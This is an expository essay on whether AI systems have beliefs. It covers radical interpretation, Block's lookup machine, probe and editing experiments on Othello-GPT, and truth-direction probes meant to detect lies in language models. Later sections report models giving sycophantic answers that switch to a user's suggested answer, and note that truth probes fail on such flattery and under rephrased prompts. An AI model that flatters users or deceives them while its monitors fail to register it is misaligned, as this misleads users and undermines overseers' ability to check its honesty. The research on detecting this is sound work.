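Interpretationists need an account of how to find the best interpretation of a system. The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis gave the classic ones in the 1970s under the name "radical interpretation". The interpretation is radical because the interpreter starts with no knowledge of the person's beliefs, desires or language. Lewis called the person Karl. In outline, the method goes like this:

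1. The interpreter collects evidence. For example, Karl looks out at the rain, says "Es regnet" and picks up an umbrella.
2. She assigns beliefs, desires and meanings together, because each depends on the others. Karl may think that it is raining and want to stay dry. But he would also pick up the umbrella if he thought that it was sunny and wanted some shade.
3. She prefers assignments on which Karl is mostly right about what is in front of him and acts sensibly given what he wants. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Here it favours the rain.
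4. She checks the result against everything else she knows about Karl and revises it where it does badly.

Davidson and Lewis disagree about what counts as evidence in the first step. As Chalmers explains, Davidson's interpreter has only Karl's behaviour, whereas Lewis's has all the facts about Karl as a physical system, including what is happening in his brain, and has to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from those.

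The difference matters when two systems behave in the same way. A second chess program might play exactly like the first but store the sentence "bring the queen out early" and consult it when planning. Davidson's interpreter has the same evidence about both programs, so she has to give them the same beliefs. Lewis's interpreter can look at the stored sentence and credit only the second program with the belief, although she may decide that the play matters more. The results of probes and interventions can therefore count as evidence on Lewis's version but not on Davidson's.

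Lewis didn't think anyone could carry out his project on Karl in practice, because nobody knows enough about Karl's brain. But researchers can read every weight and activation in an artificial neural network. Chalmers therefore proposes a version for AI that starts from the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with any relevant facts about its environment.

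Chalmers would like researchers to use this kind of interpretation to build a "thought logger", which would list an AI system's attitudes as they change. In his example, the log for a chess player contains the goal of winning and the judgement, held with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win. Since a system may have infinitely many attitudes, he suggests that the log could include only the active ones. But Dennett's chess program never has an active thought about getting its queen out early, so even a perfect log of its active attitudes would leave out this useful description of its play.

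### Do language models have beliefs?

The question matters more for AI agents that people have to trust. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, suggests that an agent's trustworthiness depends on whether it has the beliefs and desires of a trustworthy system. If these can exist without any matching signal, searching for the signal is the wrong way to check for them.

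Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that interpretationism requires patterns in the behaviour of a system as a whole, but no particular states inside it. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a version that they call objective interpretationism, which Goldstein summarises in a comment on a blog post by pauldfr. On his view, tectonic plates exist if and only if the best theory of geology includes them, which depends on whether they help to explain the data. In psychology the data are behaviour, so beliefs exist if and only if the best theory of behaviour includes them. That theory doesn't have to include structured internal representations. Nobody calls tectonic plates "as if" objects, so Goldstein sees no reason to call these beliefs "as if" mental states.

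The comparison is helpful, but tectonic plates also have edges and locations, and geologists can measure how fast they move. A belief with no internal representation has no location to check. So the comparison will mainly persuade people who already think a good explanation is enough to show that something exists.

Goldstein also holds the unusual view that each conversation with a language model is a separate agent, and that it is a mistake to look for one set of beliefs and desires for the entire model. Suppose one user tells a model to play chess recklessly and another tells the same model to play cautiously. On this view, there may be two players with the same weights, and only one of them thinks it should get its queen out early.

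Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go further and argue that models like ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, and infer other mental capacities from these. For example, they argue that answering a question implies knowledge, and that knowledge implies belief. They reject arguments that start from low-level computational details, including the argument that a model can't have beliefs because it is "just" a mechanism. On their approach, we can ascribe a belief to ChatGPT without first finding it inside the model.

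The first step is the most open to challenge. A sceptic will say that ChatGPT produces text that looks like an answer, and that we use the word "answer" loosely here, as the designer may have used "thinks" when criticising the rival program. Cappelen and Dever defend their observations against this objection. They also describe their approach as evidential, so they can treat ChatGPT's answers as evidence of beliefs without claiming that beliefs consist in patterns of behaviour. Someone could therefore accept their conclusion and still think that each belief is an internal state.

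Interpretationism doesn't guarantee that language models have beliefs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, which Goldstein wrote with Benjamin Levinstein, finds strong evidence of internal representations but leaves open whether models have beliefs and desires. For an interpretationist, the answer depends mainly on whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. If a model recommends an early queen move but warns against it when the question is rephrased, ascribing a belief about queens to the model won't help much in predicting its answers.

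### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that seems to refute any theory on which behaviour is enough for intelligence. Grzankowski (2024) retells the example in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*. Block assumes that there are only so many sensible ways to start a conversation, only so many sensible replies to each, and so on until the conversation ends. Programmers store all of these conversations in the machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It could talk about anything, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence.

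Suppose somebody records the move the chess program would make in every possible position and builds a second program that only looks up these moves. The copy will bring its queen out early in exactly the same games. "It thinks it should get its queen out early" compresses the copy's moves just as well as the original's, so the test in *Real Patterns* can't distinguish the two programs.

An interpretationist who allows only behaviour as evidence can accept this and say the copy has the belief if the original does. That isn't so strange for chess, since nobody was claiming the original had much of a mind. It is harder to accept that Block's machine believes Lisbon is lovely in spring.

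Lewis's version allows a better reply. A belief about Lisbon should help to explain many things a speaker says, such as which flights they recommend and what they would pack. In Block's machine, each reply has its own entry, so if an engineer changes the entry in which the machine praises Lisbon, its advice on flights and packing stays the same. An interpreter who can look inside can take this as a reason to deny that the machine has any such belief, but she then gives up the idea that behaviour is enough to determine whether a system has a belief.

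Interpretationists can also point out that nobody could build the machine. If there were 1,000 sensible things to type at each of 20 turns, it would need to cover 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations, and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, a blog post by jacktlab, makes a related point about language models. The smaller version of Meta's Llama 3 has 8 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens of text. That is nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter, far too many for it to have memorised them all.

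These numbers are a good reason to think that any real system that talks well isn't a lookup table, although a model may still have memorised some of its answers. They don't refute Block's argument, which requires only that the machine be possible in principle. If having beliefs is just behaving in a certain way, then even a table too large to build would have beliefs if it behaved that way.

### Looking inside

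Grzankowski uses Block's machine in arguing against judging AI systems by their behaviour alone. He criticises a 2023 paper in which Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4 a wide range of tasks, based partly on psychological research, and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence.

Grzankowski objects that such tests rely on background knowledge. Psychologists know that children's brains are much like those of adults, so when a child passes a test, they can reasonably suppose that the child passed in the way an adult would. Nobody has comparable knowledge about GPT-4. He also worries about mimicry. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was responding to small, unintentional cues from the people around him. Grzankowski holds that a system thinks only if it processes its signals because of what they mean. He uses Dretske's account of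 learning to explain how this could happen, and he concludes that researchers have to look inside the system.

An interpretationist can accept much of this. A child's brain gives psychologists a reason to expect that a child who passes one version of a test will pass similar versions. Researchers lack that reason with GPT-4, so they should run many more tests on it, or study its internal workings to find out which tests it is likely to fail. This supports the evidential claim that internal workings are a valuable guide to behaviour.

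The case of Clever Hans supports the interpretationist. The investigators put blinders on the horse and changed who asked the questions. They found, without looking inside him, that he did badly when the questioner didn't know the answer. So arithmetic was never the best interpretation of everything Hans did and would do. Grzankowski grants that this discovery came from observing more behaviour, which is why his argument also needs Block's machine.

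The disagreement is about whether signals must have their effects because of what they mean, as Grzankowski's requirement says. No signal in Dennett's chess program means that the queen should come out early, so none can have effects because it means that. If the requirement applies to each belief separately, the program doesn't believe this. An interpretationist will say the requirement is wrong. Grzankowski finds it very plausible, but he admits he has no complete account of what thinking requires. The example of the chess program won't change the mind of anyone who already agrees with him.

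### Wholes with content and parts without it

Even if the interpretationist is right, and the program really does think that it should get its queen out early, the signals inside it could still have content of their own. A committee can end up with a policy that none of its members supports, even though the members have opinions.

The chess program, at least as Cummins describes it, is itself a counterexample. It stores the position of the pieces, updates this record when the opponent moves, and uses it as a premise in its reasoning. Suppose the record has a bishop on the wrong square, and the program makes a move that would have been excellent if the bishop were there. An engineer can explain the blunder by pointing to the mistake in the record. So a program can have a belief about queens that no separate internal state carries, and also have an ordinary representation of a bishop.

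The conclusion that the parts have no content requires the further premise that content can come only from interpreting the whole. The example of the queen doesn't support that premise, and some theories contradict it. Chalmers mentions one by the philosopher Robert Williams, which uses functions to explain the content of perception and interpretation to explain the content of thought.

Someone who accepts the premise can still hold that the parts have content. On this view, the record is about the bishop because it is about the bishop under the best interpretation of the whole program. The record's content would then depend on the larger pattern, which is the constitutive claim applied to the whole system, but the record could still be wrong.

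The opposite inference fails too. An engineer could correctly decode every position the program stores and would still have to study how it chooses its moves, or watch it play, to learn that it tends to bring its queen out early.

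## Board positions inside a network trained on Othello moves

The chess program that Cummins describes has a record of the board because a programmer gave it one. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for a similar record in a network that had never received a board or any rules. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves, then tested whether it had developed internal signals for what was on each square.

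In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. The table shows the middle of the board after Black has opened at D6 (row D, column 6), which turned the disc at D5 from white to black. White can now move to any of the three squares with a dot.

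| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | | • | | • | |
| **D** | | black | black | black | |
| **E** | | white | black | • | |
| **F** | | | | | |

At this point, Othello-GPT has received only the token "D6". D5 does not appear in its input, but White can move to C6 only because D5 is now black.

### Finding the board with probes

Li and colleagues gave the network 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill, since four discs are on the board from the start. The network has eight layers, and its activation after each layer is a list of 512 numbers. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games.

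On new games, the version trained on random moves picked an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5% for the version trained on championship games and 93% for an untrained copy. Memorising games could explain the low rate, so Li and colleagues trained another copy on data with no games that open at C5, which removes a quarter of the game tree. That copy picked an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

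They then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would mislabel 47% of squares. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the numbers in the activation, mislabeled at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% they mislabeled on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, mislabeled only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with 25.5% on an untrained network.

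*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that a nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself rather than read it from the network's activations. Tests on an untrained network partly address this worry, because its activations also preserve some information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe couldn't compute the board from them. However, training might only have made the moves easier to read, in which case the probe could still be computing the board.

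### Turning over a disc inside the network

Interventions are better evidence that the network itself represents the board. Li and colleagues adjusted an activation in small steps until the nonlinear probe gave a different colour for one square, then let the network finish its prediction. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers can still use activations that the first edit did not change.

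Suppose they change D5 to white in the position above. On the edited board, White can still move to C4 and E6, can no longer move to C6, and can now move to D3, D7 and F5. If the network relies on its record of the board, its predictions should change to match.

Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits that produced positions reachable in a legal game and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones. (The D5 edit produces an unreachable position, because White can't have two discs after Black's first move.) They compared the legal moves on each edited board with the same number of the network's top predictions, counting each wrong move and each missing one as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors for reachable positions and 0.06 for unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without the edits. The unreachable positions are especially good evidence, since the network can't have memorised the legal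 moves for positions that never occur.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Because linear probes did badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's record of the board was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the labels had caused the poor results. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, while linear probes for black and white never got above 75%.

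The labels matter so much because a direction in activation space that is high when D5 is "mine" indicates a black disc on Black's turn and a white disc on White's turn. Over a whole game, its value alone is therefore a poor guide to colour. The activation may also contain a signal for whose turn it is. A nonlinear probe can combine the two signals to recover the colour, but a linear probe can only add them, which can't reverse the meaning of the D5 signal when the turn changes.

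Editing also became simpler. If x is the activation, v the probe's direction for "mine" at a square, and α a number that sets the size of the push, the edited activation is

x′ = x + αv

Nanda and colleagues applied this edit at every layer. When they changed a disc's owner, they got 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc, they got 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73. Baldwin (2024) rebuilt the linear probes in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* and also reports near-perfect edits.

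The labels "mine" and "yours" fit the network's task better than "black" and "white" because they let one rule for legal moves cover both players. Attention heads, the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier moves, also provide evidence for these labels that doesn't come from probes. Some heads take information only from one player's moves, switching between odd and even moves as the turn changes.

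The researchers chose the labels "mine" and "yours". Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves and owns no discs, so "the colour that moves next" would describe the signal just as well. The network also has information about black and white, since nonlinear probes recover it for about 98% of squares. The linear probes' failure showed only that this information wasn't in a form they could read.

Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and they suggest that the choice may depend on the observer. That seems to leave too much to the observer. Newton's law divides by the squared distance, so if later layers divide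 by the neuron's value without first taking its square root, "squared distance" is the better description of what they read.

### One board model or many local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account of the network, in which it first updates a model of the board and then uses that model to predict legal moves. Empty squares are easy to track because a square stops being empty when its token appears and never becomes empty again. Nanda and colleagues could read which squares were empty with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads. Colours are harder to track because a disc can change sides many times.

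*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on the network, found evidence that it works out the board position using many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. The report doesn't rule out that the network has also learned a single compact algorithm. The network can't replay the game and turn over the trapped discs after every move, because a game can last 60 moves and a network with eight layers can't carry out 60 steps one after another. A commenter thinks a collection of independent rules may be close to the best this architecture can do.

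*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether the network exploits superficial statistics or continuously maintains a representation of the board. The local rules suggest that it may do some of both. They replace a single algorithm for working out the board, but their results could still form a record that later layers read.

Late-game results pose a more serious challenge to the two-step account. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the correct board first appeared with the layer where the correct moves did. From about move 30, the moves often appeared in an earlier layer, and increasingly so as the game went on. This still happened when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal. An empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up, so the network may have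 a shortcut that doesn't need the whole position. But editing the network's internal board still worked after move 30, with 0.11 errors per case compared with 1.99. Their best guess is that the network has several circuits for the same task.

### Three conditions for representing a square

Harding offers a way to judge whether the signal for a square like D5 is a representation. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could misrepresent the property. She gives each condition a formal test and regards the conditions as building blocks for a theory.

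Let s be an input, here a list of moves, and h(s) the activation it produces at some layer. The task D is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is, and h(D) is the set of activations for those inputs. Z is the property, here the owner of the disc on D5. D5 always has a disc, so the label is either "mine" or "yours". A probe g takes an activation and gives a probability for each label.

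### Information

On Harding's definition, h(D) carries information about Z if and only if one can find a probe whose average loss on new inputs is below some threshold. The loss for an input is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A low average loss guarantees high mutual information, because

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − average loss.

If D5 is "mine" half of the time, the entropy H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 99% has a loss of about 0.015 bits, so the activations must carry at least 0.985 bits about D5. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" has an accuracy of 99.6%. That is an average over the whole board, but it is high enough that D5 almost certainly passes.

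Harding points out that asking how much mutual information a single activation carries makes no sense, because a quantity must vary to carry any. An activation is informative only as part of h(D), and only relative to a way of decoding it. So even the weakest of the three conditions depends on how the network processes many different games.

This condition alone is too easy to meet, as Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated. They used networks that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. From a large dataset, they picked about 70,000 pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense can't help to sort these pairs, so a network that learns from them has no need to keep track of it. They trained the same kind of network on an equal number of ordinary pairs for comparison, and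 did the same for singular subjects and singular objects. Then they probed the networks on new sentences, where a guess would be right half of the time. These are the probes' scores for one type of network:

| Property | Network trained on ordinary pairs | Network trained on pairs where the property never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject singular or plural | 79.5% | 78.8% |
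| Object singular or plural | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probes did almost equally well whether or not the property could have been useful. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word embeddings, which are lists of numbers for individual words, learned in earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started a network with random embeddings instead, the score for tense fell from 82% to 61%. In separate artificial tasks, though, networks encoded a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task.

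The automatic method for labelling tense agreed with the standard labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences were probably included by mistake. These errors are unlikely to explain why the scores are so close.

### Use

To test for use, Harding imagines an intervention a that makes D5 harder to read from the activation and leaves everything else alone. She calls this an ablation. It must satisfy

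H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

for every successful probe g for Z that is a plausible stand-in for the way later layers read the activation. In other words, every such probe must become less certain about D5. For every other property Y, the corresponding probes must give nearly the same answers as before:

D_KL(g_Y(h(s)) ‖ g_Y(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0

D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The network uses the information on input s if and only if the ablation makes its output worse in an expected way.

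For example, a probe might assign a 98% probability to D5 being "yours", which is an entropy of 0.14 bits. A complete ablation would reduce that probability to 50%, or 1 bit of entropy. The network's predictions for C6, D3, D7 and F5 should then become uncertain, but not those for C4 or E6, which are legal whoever owns D5. If all of its predictions got worse, the intervention probably damaged something else.

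The published Othello experiments push the activation towards a different label for a square, which Harding calls a "modify" intervention, rather than ablating the square in this sense. This is at least as good a test of use, because it can test predictions about which moves should appear as well as which should disappear. It controls less well for other properties. Harding warns that nothing in a method like Li and colleagues' prevents it from changing those too, and she suggests penalising any edit that shifts the readings of other probes. The low error counts are some evidence that the edits left most of the relevant squares unchanged.

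Her definition also concerns an activation at one place in the network, while both teams had to edit several layers. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, but at the next layer the probe found the original colour again. The experiments therefore support the claim that the network uses a record of D5 that extends over several layers, but they don't show that it depends on the signal at any one layer.

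*Amnesic Probing* (2020), by Elazar and colleagues, comes closer to ablation. They removed information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun, from a language model's activations and measured the effect on its word predictions. As Harding describes the method, researchers train a linear probe, delete the part of the activation it uses, and repeat this with new probes on what is left until linear probes fail. They then compare the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues found that a high probing score doesn't mean the model uses the information for its predictions.

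This method can wrongly suggest that the model uses a property, or that it doesn't. Nonlinear probes can sometimes still recover the property after the deletion, so the model may have used it even if the output doesn't change. If the output gets worse, the cause may be the loss of other properties that the deleted directions also carried.

### Misrepresentation

Harding's remaining test uses a "correct" intervention, which moves the probes' answers towards the true label. If p(s) gives the true label a probability of 1, the intervention must satisfy

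D_KL(p(s) ‖ g(a(h(s)))) < D_KL(p(s) ‖ g(h(s)))

for the same range of probes, again without disturbing other properties. Then h(s) misrepresents Z if and only if this improves the output in an expected way. Suppose that D5 is really "yours" but a probe gives that label a probability of only 10%. The distance is −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.3 bits, and a successful correction brings it closer to zero.

The edits by Li and Nanda and their colleagues show that such an error is possible. After the edit to D5, the activation encodes a white disc on that square, although the actual moves put a black one there. The network should then predict illegal moves such as D3, and undoing the edit would remove those predictions. By Harding's definition, the edited activation misrepresents D5.

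Errors that the network makes on its own would be more informative. The championship version picks an illegal move about one time in twenty, which is often enough to study. A researcher could look for a square that the probes misread in those cases, correct it, and see whether the illegal move disappears. Counting the probes' mistakes wouldn't be enough, because the probes misread more squares late in the game, when the network still predicts legal moves and correcting those squares couldn't improve its predictions.

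Yetman does not require this condition, and he also objects that Harding makes representation relative to a task, which he thinks a general theory should avoid. The objection matters little for Othello-GPT, because all it does is predict the next move. But the task does set the standard of correctness, since the edited signal is wrong because the network is supposed to follow the moves and the rules of Othello. Harding stipulates that task, whereas on the function-based theories discussed with the coin detector, it would depend on the network's training or use.

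### How much of the board one square needs

The later layers that read the D5 signal are its consumers, but they can't do anything useful with it alone. A white disc on D5 lets White move to D3 only if D4 is black, because the move has to trap a black disc between two white ones. So any description of what the consumers do with the D5 signal must also mention the signals for other squares.

Whether White can move to C6 depends only on the discs in the row, column and diagonals through C6. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the legality of a move as depending on the discs across the entire board, which is too strong for any single move. D5 shares a line with 27 of the other 63 squares, and its owner makes no difference to the legality of moves to the remaining 36.

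Li and colleagues found evidence that the network works in a similarly local way. They edited the network's signal for each square in turn and recorded how much this changed the probability of its top prediction. In the version trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. In the version trained on championship games, many other squares mattered as well. They think this is because good moves depend on more of the board than legal ones do. If so, the same square's signal may have a wider role in one network than in another.

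For the version trained on random games, the evidence best supports a circuit as the larger pattern that gives the D5 signal its content. This circuit consists of the signal for D5, the signals for squares on the same lines, and the layers that combine them. A researcher could test this by scrambling the signals for the 36 squares that share no line with D5 and then editing the D5 signal. If the edit still had its usual effect along D5's lines, that would be strong evidence against the view that the signal's content depends on the whole board.

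This supports the evidential claim about circuits, since predicting what an edit to D5 should do requires knowing about the squares around it. Testing the constitutive claim would require changing what uses the signal without changing what causes it, and *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a family of games that could help. Each game consists of a starting board B₀, a rule V for which moves are legal, and a rule U for how a move changes the board. Two games can share B₀ and U but differ in V. A list of moves that is legal in both then produces the same board, but the network has to predict different legal next moves from it.

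If a network trained on the second game had the same signal for D5, it would be natural to say that the signal was still about who owns the disc there, even though that ownership now made different moves legal. So the signal's content needn't depend on the exact rules followed by the parts of the network that read it, as long as they use it as information about that disc. If nothing read the signal, it would be like the tense signals that Ravichander and colleagues found in networks that didn't need them. It could still be about D5 under an informational theory, but not under a theory that requires use. The Othello experiments can't decide between these theories, because in all of them other parts of the network still read the signal.

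## Truth directions in language models

Othello-GPT tracks only one small board, but general language models process statements about many subjects, and researchers have looked inside them for a signal that marks whether a statement is true. A model that had this signal and relied on it would have something a lot like beliefs. The signal could also help detect lies, because a model might be lying if it asserts a statement that the signal marks as false. Asking the model what it believes is less reliable, since it could lie about that too.

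Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe how researchers train a probe for truth. The researchers label statements they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They take the activation from the end of each statement because information in these models flows only forward, which means earlier activations can't reflect the whole statement.

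If the probe works even on subjects that weren't in its training data, the model itself may sort statements into true and false, and the probe may be detecting the model's beliefs. But the probe could also have found some other property that most of the true statements happened to share.

### A classifier that failed on "not"

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell tested this method on OPT-6.7b, a language model from Facebook. They wrote 6,084 statements on six subjects: animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. Their probes, small neural networks trained on five subjects and tested on the sixth, did fairly well.

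Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got scores between 69% and 88% on the same six subjects. The statements contained hardly any negations, so they wrote negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the probes on those. The ranges in the table cover the three layers they tried.

| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on negations from the other subject |
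|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so most of these probes did worse than chance. A score of 37% is more informative than 50%, because it means the probe tended to give the wrong answer. The probe may have learned which words belong together, and "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together whether or not the sentence contains "doesn't". Levinstein and Herrmann conclude only that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not much beyond them.

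### One direction or two

Later researchers mostly used linear probes. If h is the activation and μ is the average activation in the training data, a linear probe calculates

probability that the statement is true = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The vector w is the truth direction. The further an activation lies along it, the more probable the probe takes the statement to be.

Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), found that such probes generalised better in larger models, and better still if the training data included both statements and their opposites. They also checked whether the probes were only detecting likely text. Likelihood can't be the whole explanation, because probes trained to pick out likely text did worse than chance where the true statements were the unlikely ones, though they did well on Spanish–English translations, where likelihood and truth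 had a correlation of 0.95.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation for the trouble with negation in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). On their account, truth affects activations along two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Then the activation is roughly

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is now the average for statements of that subject and form. The general direction t_G separates true from false in both forms. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P separates them in opposite ways, depending on whether the statement contains "not".

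Suppose, for example, that an activation has only two numbers, with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns to separate (1, 2) from (−1, −2), so its direction is (1, 2). Its score for a statement is the first number plus twice the second.

| Statement | True? | Activation minus the average | Score from the affirmative-only probe | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
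| Paris is in France | yes | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | no | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative-only probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly, while t_G classifies all four correctly. If t_P were (0, 1), the probe would give both negated statements a score of zero. If t_P were shorter than that, the probe would classify them correctly, but by a smaller margin than the affirmative ones. The probe therefore works on negated statements only when t_G is longer than t_P.

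Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found all of these situations at different depths in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7 of 32, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about a third. In later layers, the general direction explained more. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 they misclassified almost all the negated ones. Poulis and colleagues therefore think that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in processing before the model has separated truth from the presence of "not".

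*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which tests models from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B, questions whether negation is a general problem for probes and suggests that success depends more on the model than on the type of probe. Poulis and colleagues summarise the results as showing that truth directions generalised well across simple logical changes to a statement but less well to quiz questions.

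### Sums, stories and flattery

A signal that marks truth in general should work on more than negated statements. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require a model to keep count, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On these five-city lists, probes trained on lists of the same length scored 0.82, but probes trained on two-city lists scored only 0.57. Directions learned from sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three.

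The wording around a statement made a difference as well. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts about cities, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. A monitor trained on bare statements could therefore fail when someone asks the model to check its work. (The models in this study had at most 9 billion parameters. It also used only linear probes, and the Othello experiments showed how misleading their failures can be.)

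In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested the larger Llama 3.3 70B on statements that were true by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, in fiction or in ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. So a probe that scores "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" as true will probably do the same for "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". Perhaps the model treats the statement about Frodo as short for "in the book, Frodo carried the Ring", which is true. But the result also fits a signal for whatever is correct to say in the context, which isn't quite the same as belief.

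The same probes almost completely failed to detect flattery. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and maths questions, then asked them again with a user who claimed expertise and suggested an answer, such as someone with a PhD in mathematics who believed it was (A). They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored about 0.55 at detecting these lies.

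However, the model may not have been lying in every case. Someone who isn't sure about a maths problem can sensibly change their mind when a mathematician disagrees. If the model's beliefs sometimes changed in the same way, even a perfect belief detector would fail this test.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their data together, and it worked on every kind of statement, including the sycophantic ones. They conclude that models contain truth directions that vary in generality, from some that work in nearly every domain to some that work in only one. This explains how earlier researchers could disagree about whether a general truth direction exists when both sides had good evidence.

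### Four requirements for a belief

Without a standard for what counts as a belief, it is hard to say which of these directions, if any, represents a model's beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements, each of which a signal can meet to varying degrees. The better a signal meets them, the more useful it is to think of that signal as a belief.

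| Requirement | What it asks of the signal | Smallest possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Its readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | A set of statements with settled answers |
| Coherence | Its readings fit together logically and survive rephrasing | A statement and its negation or paraphrase |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across subjects | Statements from two different subjects |
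| Use | The model relies on it as one relies on a belief | One altered activation, with the output before and after |

A single correct reading of an activation shows very little about accuracy without many others, because it could be right by chance. Even with a large set of readings, it is hard to tell whether a direction tracks truth or something that usually accompanies it, because researchers can use only statements whose truth is settled. Among those statements, "true" usually coincides with "true and easy to check online" and with "accepted by scientists".

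We can test coherence without knowing the answers. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so the probabilities for the two statements should add up to 1. Burns and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to look for a truth direction without labels. But many other properties pass the same test. For example, "true in the world of Sherlock Holmes" also applies to exactly one of a statement and its negation, at least for questions that the stories settle.

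Use is the only requirement that a researcher can begin to test on a single activation. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of someone who wants to save money and can buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. The model recommends the first because it is cheaper. Suppose a researcher finds the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" and pushes it toward falsity. If the model now recommends the $75 record player "because it is cheaper", it was probably relying on that activation. But the researcher must first use many other activations to find the truth direction, and one changed answer could be an accident.

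The result also depends on what else the model represents, including the prices and the customer's wish to save money. A model with the goal of misleading the customer could use an accurate belief about the prices to recommend the wrong record player. So although researchers can test use on a single activation, they can interpret the result only in light of the model's other states.

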